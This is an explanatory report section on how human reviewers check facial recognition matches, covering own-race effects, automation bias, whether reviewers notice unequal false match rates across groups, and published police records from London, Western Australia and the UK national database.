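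In White and colleagues' passport experiment, reviewers were slightly more accurate with non-Caucasian faces. They were right on 52.3% of the candidate lists for 133 non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1% of the lists for 587 Caucasian applicants. Reviewers chose fewer wrong people from the non-Caucasian lists, and the pattern was similar for students, passport officers and specialist examiners.

This doesn't disprove the own-race effect. White and colleagues made the comparison only after the experiment, without accounting for the reviewers' own ethnicity. They suspect that the software found closer look-alikes for Caucasian applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian. If so, the make-up of the database affected accuracy more than any own-race effect did.

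An experiment with witnesses by Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, supports this explanation. They took a person who was not in the database and searched for his closest look-alike among 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 pictures of African American men. They then put each look-alike in a line-up with the same five other men. The larger the collection, the more often witnesses wrongly chose the look-alike, and the more confident they were. Argueta and colleagues note that the number of people from the same demographic group matters most, because adding men to a database makes searches for men harder but barely affects searches for women.

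A group's over-representation in a police database can therefore harm its innocent members in two ways. They get more false matches, and when candidate lists have a fixed length, reviewers also have to reject faces that look more like the person in the search image. Choosing reviewers from the same group would not remove these look-alikes from the list.

### People and software on the same faces

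Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, gave people and software the same questions. They took celebrity photographs from two public collections and checked them by hand, because wrong names, duplicate pictures and identical backgrounds can distort a comparison between groups. They balanced the questions by sex and skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale.

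The 545 participants, all US residents, judged pairs of faces and searched for a person among nine faces, which always included a correct match. All the faces in a question had the same sex and skin type. The software included six systems that the researchers trained and three commercial products. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Faces | People, pairs | People, searches | Academic systems, pairs | Commercial systems, pairs |
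|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 73.4% | 55.5% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 80.1% | 73.1% | 94.7% | 99.9% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 78.7% | 67.2% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 83.1% | 78.3% | 94.9% | 98.9% |

Dooley and colleagues conclude that people and the academic systems were biased to a similar degree. The ratios of errors on the pairs fit this conclusion, since both made about 1.6 times as many errors on darker-skinned women as on lighter-skinned men. But the gap was almost 10 percentage points for people and only 3 for the academic systems, because people made more errors on every group. The evidence for equal bias is also weakened by imprecise estimates for the academic systems. For example, their odds of a correct answer on a pair of men could have been anywhere from 1.02 to 1.61 times their odds on a pair of women.

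Participants were only slightly more accurate when the faces in a pair shared their skin type (1.0 percentage point higher) or their sex (1.2 points higher). Accuracy differed more by the sex and skin type of the faces themselves. Participants correctly judged 81.6% of male pairs compared with 76.1% of female pairs, and 80.9% of lighter-skinned pairs compared with 76.7% of darker-skinned pairs.

Participants of both sexes and all skin types were more accurate on men's faces, so adding female reviewers would probably not remove the difference. Software also tends to produce more false matches for women. If reviewers wrongly accept a larger share of those than of men's false matches, review will increase the ratio of women's false matches to men's, whoever the reviewers are. But Dooley and colleagues report overall accuracy rather than wrongful acceptances, so their results do not show whether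 reviewers do this. Some participants may also have recognised the celebrities. If they knew more of the men, or more of the lighter-skinned people, that would explain part of the difference in accuracy.

The advantage for faces of one's own skin type was 4.5 points in the search task, compared with 1.0 for pairs, possibly because comparing one face with nine others demands more of short-term memory. Earlier studies cited in *Investigating the other race effect* found that people can hold fewer other-race faces in mind at once. The own-race effect may therefore be a greater problem with candidate lists than with single alerts. It may also affect a guard who glances at a passer-by and then looks down at a screen.

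### What has changed since the older machine results

Jeckeln, Yavuzcan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, describe a test in which facial recognition algorithms from 2006 showed a stronger own-race effect than people. Algorithms from Western countries were much less accurate with East Asian faces than with Caucasian faces, and the reverse was true of algorithms from East Asia. People had only a small own-race advantage and were more accurate than the algorithms in every condition.

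Jeckeln and colleagues used an open-source algorithm to find 83 difficult pairs of Black and White faces for their own experiment, then kept the 20 that the first 37 participants had found hardest. The final results came from 54 Black and 51 White participants, whose median AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.67. Accuracy did not differ significantly by the race of the participant or of the face. The researchers had aimed to select pairs that were equally hard for both groups, so this result is not evidence against the own-race effect.

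Two leading commercial systems made no errors. An older open-source system had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on White faces but 0.72 on Black faces. An organisation that builds its own system from open-source software could therefore still have a racial gap in accuracy that the best commercial products no longer have on this test.

Jeckeln and colleagues warn that the perfect scores do not mean face recognition is now fair. The test included only ten pairs for each race, five of which showed different people. Five pairs are too few to distinguish a system that wrongly matches one pair in 50 from one that wrongly matches one in 15,000, and NIST's 2025 results include differences that large. As overall accuracy has improved, differences between groups now appear mainly in rare false matches, which researchers can find only with very large collections of photographs.

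Algorithms often disagree with one another and are less accurate for races that were under-represented in their training data, according to the University of Notre Dame's summary of the 2026 study by Dobolyi and colleagues. The accuracy of the study's 4,000 human participants depended on their own race, the race of the face and their individual ability.

### Assigning reviewers to faces of their own race

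If people judge faces of their own race more accurately, an organisation could send each case to a reviewer of the same race as the person in the picture. Flores-Saviaga, Curtis and Savage (2023) tested this in *Inclusive Portraits* with 160 online workers who had never done such work, 40 from each of the study's four categories (African American, Asian, Caucasian and Indian).

Half of each group judged 32 items, eight from each race. The other half judged a similar number, all from their own race. The pictures came from a public collection for studying racial bias, and the researchers chose pairs that at least one of five facial recognition models had got wrong. The table shows the workers' median accuracy.

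| Workers | Mixed faces | Own-race faces | Gain in percentage points | Gain as reported | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 75.0% | 81.3% | 6.3 | 8.33% | 0.037 |
| Asian | 71.9% | 81.3% | 9.4 | 13.04% | 0.045 |
| Caucasian | 65.6% | 68.8% | 3.1 | 4.75% | 0.249 |
| Indian | 68.8% | 84.4% | 15.6 | 22.73% | 0.018 |

The reported gains are relative percentages, which makes them look larger. The 22.73% gain for Indian workers means that their median score rose from 22 to 27 correct answers out of 32. For the other groups, the median rose by one, two or three answers.

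Flores-Saviaga and colleagues conclude that the method significantly helps people of colour but not Caucasians. Their p-values don't support such a precise conclusion. None is below 0.0125, the threshold for four tests under a common correction (Bonferroni's). The researchers also didn't test whether the gain was smaller for Caucasian workers than for the others. But all four groups improved, so the combined evidence for some overall gain is stronger than the evidence from any single group. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives a p-value of about 0.003.

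It is harder to tell what caused the gain. Workers in the own-race condition saw different faces from those in the mixed condition, so a group could have improved simply because its own faces were easier. A quarter of the mixed faces were also from the worker's own race. If the effects add up, then:

gain = ¾ × own-race advantage + (ease of own-race faces − average ease of all four groups' faces)

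For any one group, the experiment cannot separate the own-race advantage from the ease of that group's pairs. The Indian workers, for example, may have gained most because the Indian pairs were easy. Averaging the gains of all four groups cancels out these differences in ease. The average gain is 8.6 points, which implies an own-race advantage of about 11 points, though this estimate is rough because it uses medians.

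An 11-point advantage would be several times larger than those in the other matching experiments, so something else may have contributed. Workers who see only one group's faces may learn what to look for. Each worker also saw only a few of the 2,000 pairs available for each race, so one condition may have had easier pairs by chance. With 20 workers in each cell, a few unusually good workers could have raised a median. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone bases a review system on its results.

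Even if the gain is real, the experiment does not establish that own-race review makes outcomes fairer. That would require comparing accuracy on each group of faces under both kinds of review, but Flores-Saviaga and colleagues report the mixed condition only by the reviewer's race, not by the race of the face. In the own-race condition, reviewers got 31% of the Caucasian faces wrong, nearly twice the 16% for Indian faces. The five models had already judged 75% to 100% of the Caucasian pairs correctly in a separate test, which suggests that the remaining ones were unusually hard and may explain the difference.

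### Objections to matching by race

To choose a reviewer based on race, somebody first has to decide the race of the person in the picture. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation may not know the person's race, that software that guesses race may also be biased, and that many people are multiracial. Reviewers would also have to disclose their own race, which raises privacy concerns and could expose them to stigma or discrimination.

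Assigning reviewers to faces from their own demographic group would also make the workload unequal. If a system produced five times as many false matches for one group as for another, reviewers from the first group would handle five-sixths of the false matches. A building with only one guard on duty could not use this method.

Race may also be a poor indicator of the skill an employer wants. One explanation of the own-race effect is that people get better at telling apart the kinds of faces they see most. A 2019 study cited in *Investigating the other race effect* found that social contact with another group in childhood improved recognition of its faces, but contact in adulthood did not. If this explanation is right, who a reviewer grew up with matters more than the reviewer's race. A rival explanation is that people pay less attention to the faces of people they regard as outsiders. If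 so, instructions or incentives might help reviewers of any background.

Selecting reviewers by ability looks more promising. The passport staff in White and colleagues' experiment differed in accuracy by far more than the two or three points separating own-race from other-race faces in the best-controlled tests. Selection might not reduce the own-race effect itself. *Perceptual Tuning Through Contact* (2020) notes some support in earlier research for the idea that the effect may be unrelated to general ability with faces. But *Super recognisers show an advantage for other race* (Robertson, 2019) reports that super-recognisers' advantage extends to other-race faces. Robertson tested only White participants, so the result doesn't show whether selection would work equally well for reviewers from other groups.

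An employer could check this by testing applicants on faces from each group they will have to judge. Jeckeln and O'Toole developed their test partly because no public test measured individuals' ability with own-race and other-race faces. Where two people must confirm every match, an employer could also pair reviewers with different backgrounds, which doesn't require classifying the people in the pictures. This should help only if the reviewers judge independently and both have to agree.

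### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measures how the own-race effect combines with automation bias. To measure that, researchers would need reviewers from at least two racial groups to judge faces from each group, with and without a system's answer. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this. This is the central gap in the evidence, because reviewers at work almost always know that the system has declared a match.

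Several recent studies partly address this question. Edakoth and colleagues tested hundreds of Black and White reviewers on real false matches, but they withheld the system's answer and reported no results by race. Jeckeln and O'Toole compared both groups of participants on both groups of faces, but did not study advice from a system. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues did study advice, in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, but they focused on when a reviewer should see it.

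Combining the results of separate experiments cannot fill the gap. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right about 85% of own-race pairs and 80% of other-race pairs. The reviewer then gets answers from a system that is right 95% of the time, and copies them without further thought on 20% of own-race pairs and 40% of other-race pairs because the latter are harder. If the reviewer's own judgement is equally good on all pairs of each kind, the results are:

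| | Own-race faces | Other-race faces | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Accuracy with the system | 87% | 86% | 1 |
| False matches accepted without seeing the answer | 15% | 20% | 5 |
| False matches accepted after seeing the answer | 32% | 52% | 20 |

The system's help almost eliminates the difference in overall accuracy but quadruples the gap in wrongful acceptances. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the system had made review fairer, even though innocent people from the other group had become much more likely to be harmed by its mistakes. Researchers don't yet know whether real reviewers rely more on the system for other-race faces, or how much more.

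## Whether reviewers notice that a system treats groups unequally

A reviewer can be good at rejecting false matches for years without ever noticing that most of them are of one group, such as older women. Noticing this is a separate task because the pattern exists only across many cases.

Catching the same share of false matches in every group doesn't change the group ratio, so an operator who wants to lower it will usually have to change the threshold, the watch list or the product. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and the reviewer may be the only person who looks at the alerts.

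The two faces in a false alert usually belong to the same group, so the pair contains no sign of unequal treatment. To detect unequal treatment, the reviewer would have to compare the alerts with all the people who walked past without setting one off, whom the reviewer never sees.

### How much ten false matches can reveal

Suppose a group makes up half the crowd and a reviewer has handled ten false matches. If the system treats both halves alike, each false match is equally likely to come from either half, like a coin toss. The chance that at least eight of the ten fall on the group is:

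(45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 56 / 1,024 = 5.5%

The three numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways that exactly eight, nine or ten false matches can come from the group. If a reviewer would be just as struck by eight or more from the other half, the probability doubles to 11%. Reviewers can also compare people by sex, age and race, and with so many possible comparisons, even a fair system will often appear to treat some group unfairly.

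A reviewer who raised the alarm at eight out of ten false matches would also miss many unfair systems. The table shows how often a reviewer would raise the alarm under this rule and under a similar rule for 100 false matches.

| The group's false match rate, compared with everyone else's | At least 8 of 10 false matches | At least 59 of 100 false matches |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5.5% | 4.4% |
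| Twice as high | 30% | 96% |
| Five times as high | 78% | Almost 100% |

Unequal treatment of a smaller group is harder to detect. If a group makes up a tenth of the crowd and gets three of ten false matches, its false match rate in that sample is nearly four times everyone else's. Yet a fair system would give the group three or more of the ten about 7% of the time. The reviewer would also have to know the group's share of the crowd to notice the difference in rates.

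All of this assumes that reviewers know which matches were false, and often nobody finds out. If a shop assistant turns away an innocent customer who doesn't argue, the assistant will remember the case as a success. In the earlier watch list example, reviewers rejected 9 of 10 false matches in group 1 and 35 of 50 in group 2. If they knew only about the ones they rejected, they would think group 2 had 3.9 times as many false matches as group 1, when it actually had 5 times as many. If they were worse at judging group 2's faces, they would miss more of its false matches, and the system would look fairer to them.

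### What a shared log adds

A log that pools every reviewer's cases solves the problem of small numbers. If seven reviewers split the 35 false alerts a week in Grother's casino equally, each would need 20 weeks to see 100, but the shared log would contain 100 after three weeks. A small shop with one false alert a month would have to pool its records with those of other shops that use the same system and settings.

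Pooling the reviewers' decisions doesn't show which decisions were wrong, however. The operator would also need to check whether the matches were correct for a sample of alerts, including accepted ones, for instance by using identity documents or having an examiner compare the pictures without seeing the earlier decision. The log would have to record each person's group, which raises the same problems of privacy and classification as assigning reviewers by race. The operator would also need to estimate how many people from each group walked past the camera. A police force can report its false alerts by ethnicity only if it has records of this kind.

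*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a software monitor that alerts the person overseeing a system to possibly unfair outputs. The paper also argues that this person might learn from experience to predict when the system will produce such outputs, but it reports no experiment showing this.

### Unfairness as a signal to detect

Signal detection theory, which earlier sections applied to pairs of faces, also applies to detecting unfairness in a system. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors that an overseer has to detect. The overseer's sensitivity to these errors and readiness to report them depend on the task, the system and the person.

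Judging whether a system is unfair, unlike judging whether it is inaccurate, requires someone to choose a standard first. If a group makes up 80% of the crowd and gets 80% of the false matches, the system is fair if the standard is equal false match rates, but unfair if the standard is an equal number of wrongful stops for each group. Two reviewers with different standards could look at the same log and disagree about whether there was anything to report.

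An overseer also has to be able to notice the relevant information. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a poor interface, too little time, inattention, low motivation or a lack of training can all prevent this. A watch list reviewer has a more basic difficulty, because ten cases don't contain enough information. Suppose again that the group makes up half the crowd and has twice the false match rate of everyone else. Of ten false matches, it should get 6.67 on average, compared with 5 under a fair system, and chance alone typically moves the number up or down by about 1.54. The highest sensitivity anyone could achieve is therefore about:

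d′ = (6.67 − 5) / 1.54 = 1.1

With 100 false matches, it rises to 3.4. A reviewer with ten cases cannot get past 1.1, even with unlimited training and perfect recall of every case. An operator who wants reviewers to spot unfairness should give them the pooled figures before spending money on vigilance training.

### Good at cases, poor at patterns

People can be good at spotting unjust decisions and still overlook the pattern in them. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, using pay-rise decisions supposedly made by a panel of supervisors. Participants first learned the rule for deserving a rise, based on three performance scores. After reading that there had been complaints about bias, they went through 256 decisions and flagged any that looked biased. In one version, the panel denied a rise to half of the women who deserved one and gave a rise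 to half of the men who didn't. In another, it favoured women over men in the same way.

Participants judged the individual cases fairly well, with a d′ of about 1.7. Afterwards they rated the panel's overall bias on a scale from 0 (against men) to 4 (against women), with 2 meaning no bias. The panel that discriminated against women got an average of 3.01, about one point from the middle. The panel that discriminated equally strongly against men got 1.62, only about 0.4 from the middle. A third panel that treated men and women alike got 2.24. The ratings reflected the panels' actual bias, but they were skewed towards what people already believed about pay.

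The clearest result comes from a version in which participants had no stereotype to guide them. The panel assigned trainees to one of two equally good departments, and its mistakes depended on gender. It sent 32 women who belonged in the first department to the second, but no women who belonged in the second to the first, and it did the opposite with men. Participants were better at spotting individual mistakes than in the pay task (d′ of 2.18). But when they rated how often each kind of mistake had happened to women, on a scale from 0 to 6, they gave 2.95 to the mistake that happened 32 times and 2.94 to the one that never happened.

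The decisions came from an imaginary panel, not software, and all the participants were White. If the result holds for faces, though, reviewers who have heard that facial recognition misidentifies Black people may look for that pattern and may see it where it doesn't exist. They would be less likely to notice an unfamiliar pattern, such as the high false match rates for people over 65.

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) found a similar split with a simulated hiring algorithm. For 130 of the 260 German-speaking participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants 10 percentage points below equally qualified Germans and never put them in the final selection. When asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, 54 of these 130 (41%) said yes, as did 15 of the 130 (12%) whose algorithm was fair. As hit and false alarm rates, these figures give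 a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 0.7. The positive criterion means that participants were reluctant to call the algorithm biased.

Participants with the biased algorithm changed its scores by about a quarter more than other participants. But those who changed the scores most were no more likely to say that the algorithm was biased. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that people may have corrected individual scores without noticing the systematic bias, or noticed it but not called it bias. Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to report bias.

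### Professionals who knew that the system discriminated

The largest experiment on whether reviewers would act on a system's unequal treatment of groups if told about it comes from hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done at the sums or how much that person had repaid.

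The researchers randomly varied the help the professionals received. One group chose alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The second and third groups didn't have to discover any bias themselves, because they read beforehand whether relying on their system could lead them to discriminate and saw how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

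Knowing about the discrimination made no difference to how closely the professionals followed the system. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, though they didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. On their own, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, they discriminated against women, and Italians were at a disadvantage too. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so the systems added to those preferences without replacing them.

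In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants explained why they might not intervene. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to overrule a system. They complained that they never got feedback on their own decisions or the system's, so they couldn't judge the results. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring outcomes in addition to reviewing single decisions.

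The lack of feedback and the loyalty to the employer should carry over to facial recognition, since a guard or shop assistant has less standing to question a company's system than a bank manager does. The finding that a warning isn't enough probably carries over too. A guard who has been warned that the system makes more mistakes with Black women still can't tell from the warning whether a particular alert is a mistake.

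Other parts of the result are specific to hiring and lending. The generic system was more accurate than the fair one on the data used to build them (about 91% against 85%), so a professional who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. Nobody gains in this way from a false match. A reviewer can also look for the right answer in the two pictures, while a recruiter has to guess how somebody will perform. The professionals often saw a man and a woman side by side, with the gender grade printed next to each, which made the unequal treatment much easier to see than in a series of alerts. The experiment therefore can't show how often reviewers would notice a facial recognition system's bias, but it weakens the assumption that noticing it would be enough.

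### Following a biased system, and learning from it

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to pick three of five job candidates for interview, without warning them that the system might be biased. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth was unqualified. Without recommendations, participants picked mostly White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when a simulated system favoured White candidates about as often as real language models do, and to 90% when it recommended only White candidates. When the system favoured the other group to the same degrees, the figure fell to 25% and 9%.

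In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson concludes that people accept a system's bias unless it is obvious. The study's design made bias easy to accept, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and no single choice among them was a mistake. The bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw just three sets, each with a different degree of bias. Reviewers of facial recognition matches have more reason to object to a false match, because accepting one is always an error.

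People seem to recognise bias most readily when they see its results. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), 769 people looked at a system that reads facial expressions, and some saw skewed training pictures, for example with mostly White happy faces and mostly Black sad ones. Most noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They became suspicious when the system visibly made more mistakes with one group. Black participants were more likely to notice the skewed pictures, mainly when the unhappy faces were Black. A diverse team of reviewers might therefore spot some problems sooner, but a table of false matches by group would probably help any team more than an explanation of how the software was trained.

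A biased system may also affect decisions that people later make without it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify 60 images of fictitious tissue samples with the help of a system whose errors all went in the same direction, and then 25 more on their own. In their earlier work, people had continued to make the system's errors after its help stopped. In the new experiments, a warning reduced these errors, and telling people how often the system was wrong worked better than telling them how often it was right. However, people who had both the warning and the system still made more errors than people who worked alone.

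For a watch list, this could mean that reviewers who have accepted many false matches of one group keep seeing resemblances in that group after the operator installs a fairer system. Nobody appears to have tested this with faces. Measuring overall accuracy might not reveal the effect. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) found that recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required and changed which errors they made, while their performance stayed the same. Experts were just as susceptible as novices.

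Explanations may do more than a general warning. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's AI-assisted decisions fairer in an experiment on parole. However, a similarity score for two faces is harder to break down than a parole file, which contains separate facts that an explanation can refer to.

### How fair the system seems to the people scanned

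The people being scanned are even less able to see the pattern, because each of them knows only about their own case. How fair a system seems to them can also differ from how fair it is. In four studies reported in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer when it came from AI than when it came from a human, and were more willing to accept it. If the same is true of face scans, people may object less to being turned away when a guard tells them that the computer found a match.

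An operator should be careful about treating a lack of complaints as a sign that the system is fair. If one group is less inclined to complain, or expects less from complaining, more of its false matches will go unrecorded. Complaints are still worth logging, because a customer protesting and showing an identity card is one of the few ways staff can learn that a match was false.

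## Records from police and shops where staff review matches

Some police forces and retailers have published figures on how many matches their facial recognition systems declared and what staff did next. These figures show how review works in practice, where police officers and shop staff deal with moving people, poor pictures and alerts from a system that their employer chose. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, researchers choose which pairs of faces people see and know which ones are true matches. However, the published figures rarely show whether review treats groups equally.

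### Live police cameras in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials between June 2018 and February 2019. After each alert, officers compared the camera picture with the watch list picture and decided whether colleagues in the street should stop the person. The *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) covers 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and decided to act on 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 8 of the 22 matches were correct and 14 were wrong.

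These counts are enough to calculate a minimum for the officers' wrongful acceptance rate. Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected alerts, but if all 16 alerts were false, the rate was:

14 / (14 + 16) = 47%

If some of the 16 were true matches, officers rejected fewer false ones and the rate was higher. Counting the four people lost in the crowd could also only raise the rate. With so few cases, chance alone could move it by almost 20 percentage points either way, but it is still well above the 21% that Edakoth and colleagues measured for the hardest look-alikes. The officers had worse pictures than Edakoth's participants and, unlike them, knew that the system had declared a match. Fussey and Murray also observed a "presumption to intervene", a tendency among officers to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone.

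Review still spared up to 16 innocent people a stop, but the report's counts are too small to compare groups.

The share of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts known to be false fell from at least 33% in the trials to 0.5% in 2024–25. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the force had 2,077 live alerts in that period, of which 2,067 were true, and made 962 arrests. According to the force's annual report (2025), its cameras scanned more than three million faces over the same period. Human review did not cause the fall in false alerts, because the system raises an alert before anyone reviews it.

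The improvement also changes the reviewer's task. In Grother's casino example, 35 of 36 alerts were false, whereas a London officer sees about one false alert in 200. Police lists are long, and forces can put cameras where wanted people are likely to pass, so there are many more true matches. An officer who accepted every alert would be right 99.5% of the time but would never catch a mistake. Fysh and Bindemann's students were in a similar position, and they judged wrongly labelled pairs badly after a long run of correct labels.

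### Eight of ten false alerts

According to the Metropolitan Police's annual report, eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. These ten cases are not enough to judge the system, because that also requires knowing the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras.

| Black people's share of the crowd | Their false alert rate divided by everyone else's |
|---|---|
| 14% (as in London as a whole) | 25 |
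| 40% | 6 |
| 50% | 4 |

Even the lowest of these ratios would be a serious imbalance if it reflected the system's real error rates, but with only ten cases, much of the imbalance could be due to chance. The watch list imbalance effect could also explain part of it, if Black people are over-represented on the list.

The eight cases also concern the system's errors, not the officers' decisions. Testing whether review reduced the imbalance would require comparing the share of false alerts that officers accepted for Black people with the share they accepted for everyone else. With only two false alerts for everyone else, the second share could be 0%, 50% or 100%. At two a year, the force would need 50 years to collect 100 of them. Live police cameras with a strict threshold therefore produce too few errors to test this, unless many forces pool their data or keep possible matches that score just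 below the threshold to use in tests.

### Western Australia's nine false alerts

Police in Western Australia finished a five-month trial of live facial recognition cameras at the end of October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists 1,380,882 scans, 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts over 100 deployments. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) puts the total number of alerts at 292. McConvey's *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (2026) names NEC as the supplier. NEC also made the algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested for the Metropolitan Police in 2023.

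The police put the error rate at 0.00065% by dividing the nine false alerts by the number of scans. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes this calculation. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.1%, which is the chance that an alert shown to an officer is wrong.

The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that each of the nine false alerts led to an interaction with the person but none led to an arrest. The wrongful acceptance rate was therefore 100% if the harm is being stopped by police, and zero if the harm is arrest. Officers may have used the interaction to review the match, since they can settle a doubtful one by asking for a name. That works well against wrongful arrest, but innocent people still have to prove who they are to the police, and people in a group with more false alerts have to do so more often.

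Nine cases are too few to establish that officers never reject a false alert on sight. If officers rejected a quarter of false alerts, there would still be about an 8% chance that all nine led to an interaction. Officers may also have dismissed other alerts on the screen without anyone counting them as incorrect. Blanch added that none of the nine people complained, but someone the police stop for a few minutes may not know there is anything to complain about.

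The arrests are hard to interpret too. Police said the alerts also led officers to 146 registered sex offenders and ten people who needed a welfare check. Adding the arrests and the incorrect alerts gives 287, close to the total of 292. But one person could belong to two categories, and EconoTimes notes that the link between alerts and arrests is unspecified.

The published totals don't break down the nine people by ethnicity. This omission is important because Aboriginal advocates and a privacy watchdog had called the consultation on the trial rushed and inadequate, according to *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA* (Burt, 2026). Police drew the alert list from their own databases, so the imbalance effect could also arise here if Aboriginal people are over-represented in them.

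### The UK's national database and its manual safeguards

Database searches give reviewers much more work than live cameras do. In its *Summary* (2025) of the NPL's test, the Home Office says UK forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. A trained operator compares the returned faces with the probe image. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it again and must look for other evidence before acting.

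Quinn reported that the test's false match rate was 0.04% for white subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The NPL found a rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a force that recorded its errors only by ethnicity would miss how much higher the rate was for Black women. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* also notes statistically significant differences between age groups.

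The Home Office describes the problem more mildly. It says that at the setting police use, the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It relies on the two manual checks to keep these errors from affecting investigations, and after the test, police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of the checks. The Home Office also decided to replace the algorithm, which suggests that it did not consider the checks a permanent solution.

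The NPL tested the algorithm and not the people who check its results, so its report cannot show whether the safeguard works. Suppose the operator and the investigating officer each reject 80% of the false matches they see, for every group, and make their mistakes independently. Then 4% of false matches survive both checks:

Black subjects, after two checks: 5.5% × 4% = 0.22%

white subjects, with no checks at all: 0.04%

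Even with review, searches for Black subjects would end in a wrongly accepted match more than five times as often as unreviewed searches for white subjects. Assuming that the reviewers judge independently is also generous, because the investigating officer knows that a trained colleague has already confirmed the match. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, people followed an answer from a human as readily as one from a computer.

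Police relied on these checks while they knew about the bias. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces argued successfully against a stricter threshold that reduced the bias, because it gave them fewer potential suspects. Documents from the dispute show that the change cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

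The forces had a real concern, since some of the 42 matches lost in every 100 searches may have been correct. But only matches to the right person were useful. Records of how often operators and investigators had been confirming such matches, broken down by group, would have shown how many useful matches the stricter threshold removed and which groups it protected.

### What the police inspectorate found

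The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police in England and Wales, to examine these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. Operators therefore had possible matches to check from about 216,000 searches.

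The inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without sufficient checks, and that police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. These findings don't include a rate of insufficient checks or show whether officers checked less carefully for one group than for another, but they do contradict the assumption that every match goes through the full procedure. The first step in the earlier calculation depends on that assumption, because two people can each reject 80% of false matches only if both of them check the matches.

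The missing records make it difficult to answer the question about affected people, because inspectors can't trace someone back to a false match if no one recorded why police investigated that person. In a statement, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' leads on forensics, race disparity and other subjects criticised the use of the tool without adequate safeguards (APCC, 2025). They acknowledged that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but attributed this more to luck than to design.

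The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited police use of facial recognition and found weaker compliance for database searches than for live cameras, including in record keeping and checks for bias (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). Computer Weekly reported that police in Scotland hold almost no data on how they use such searches.

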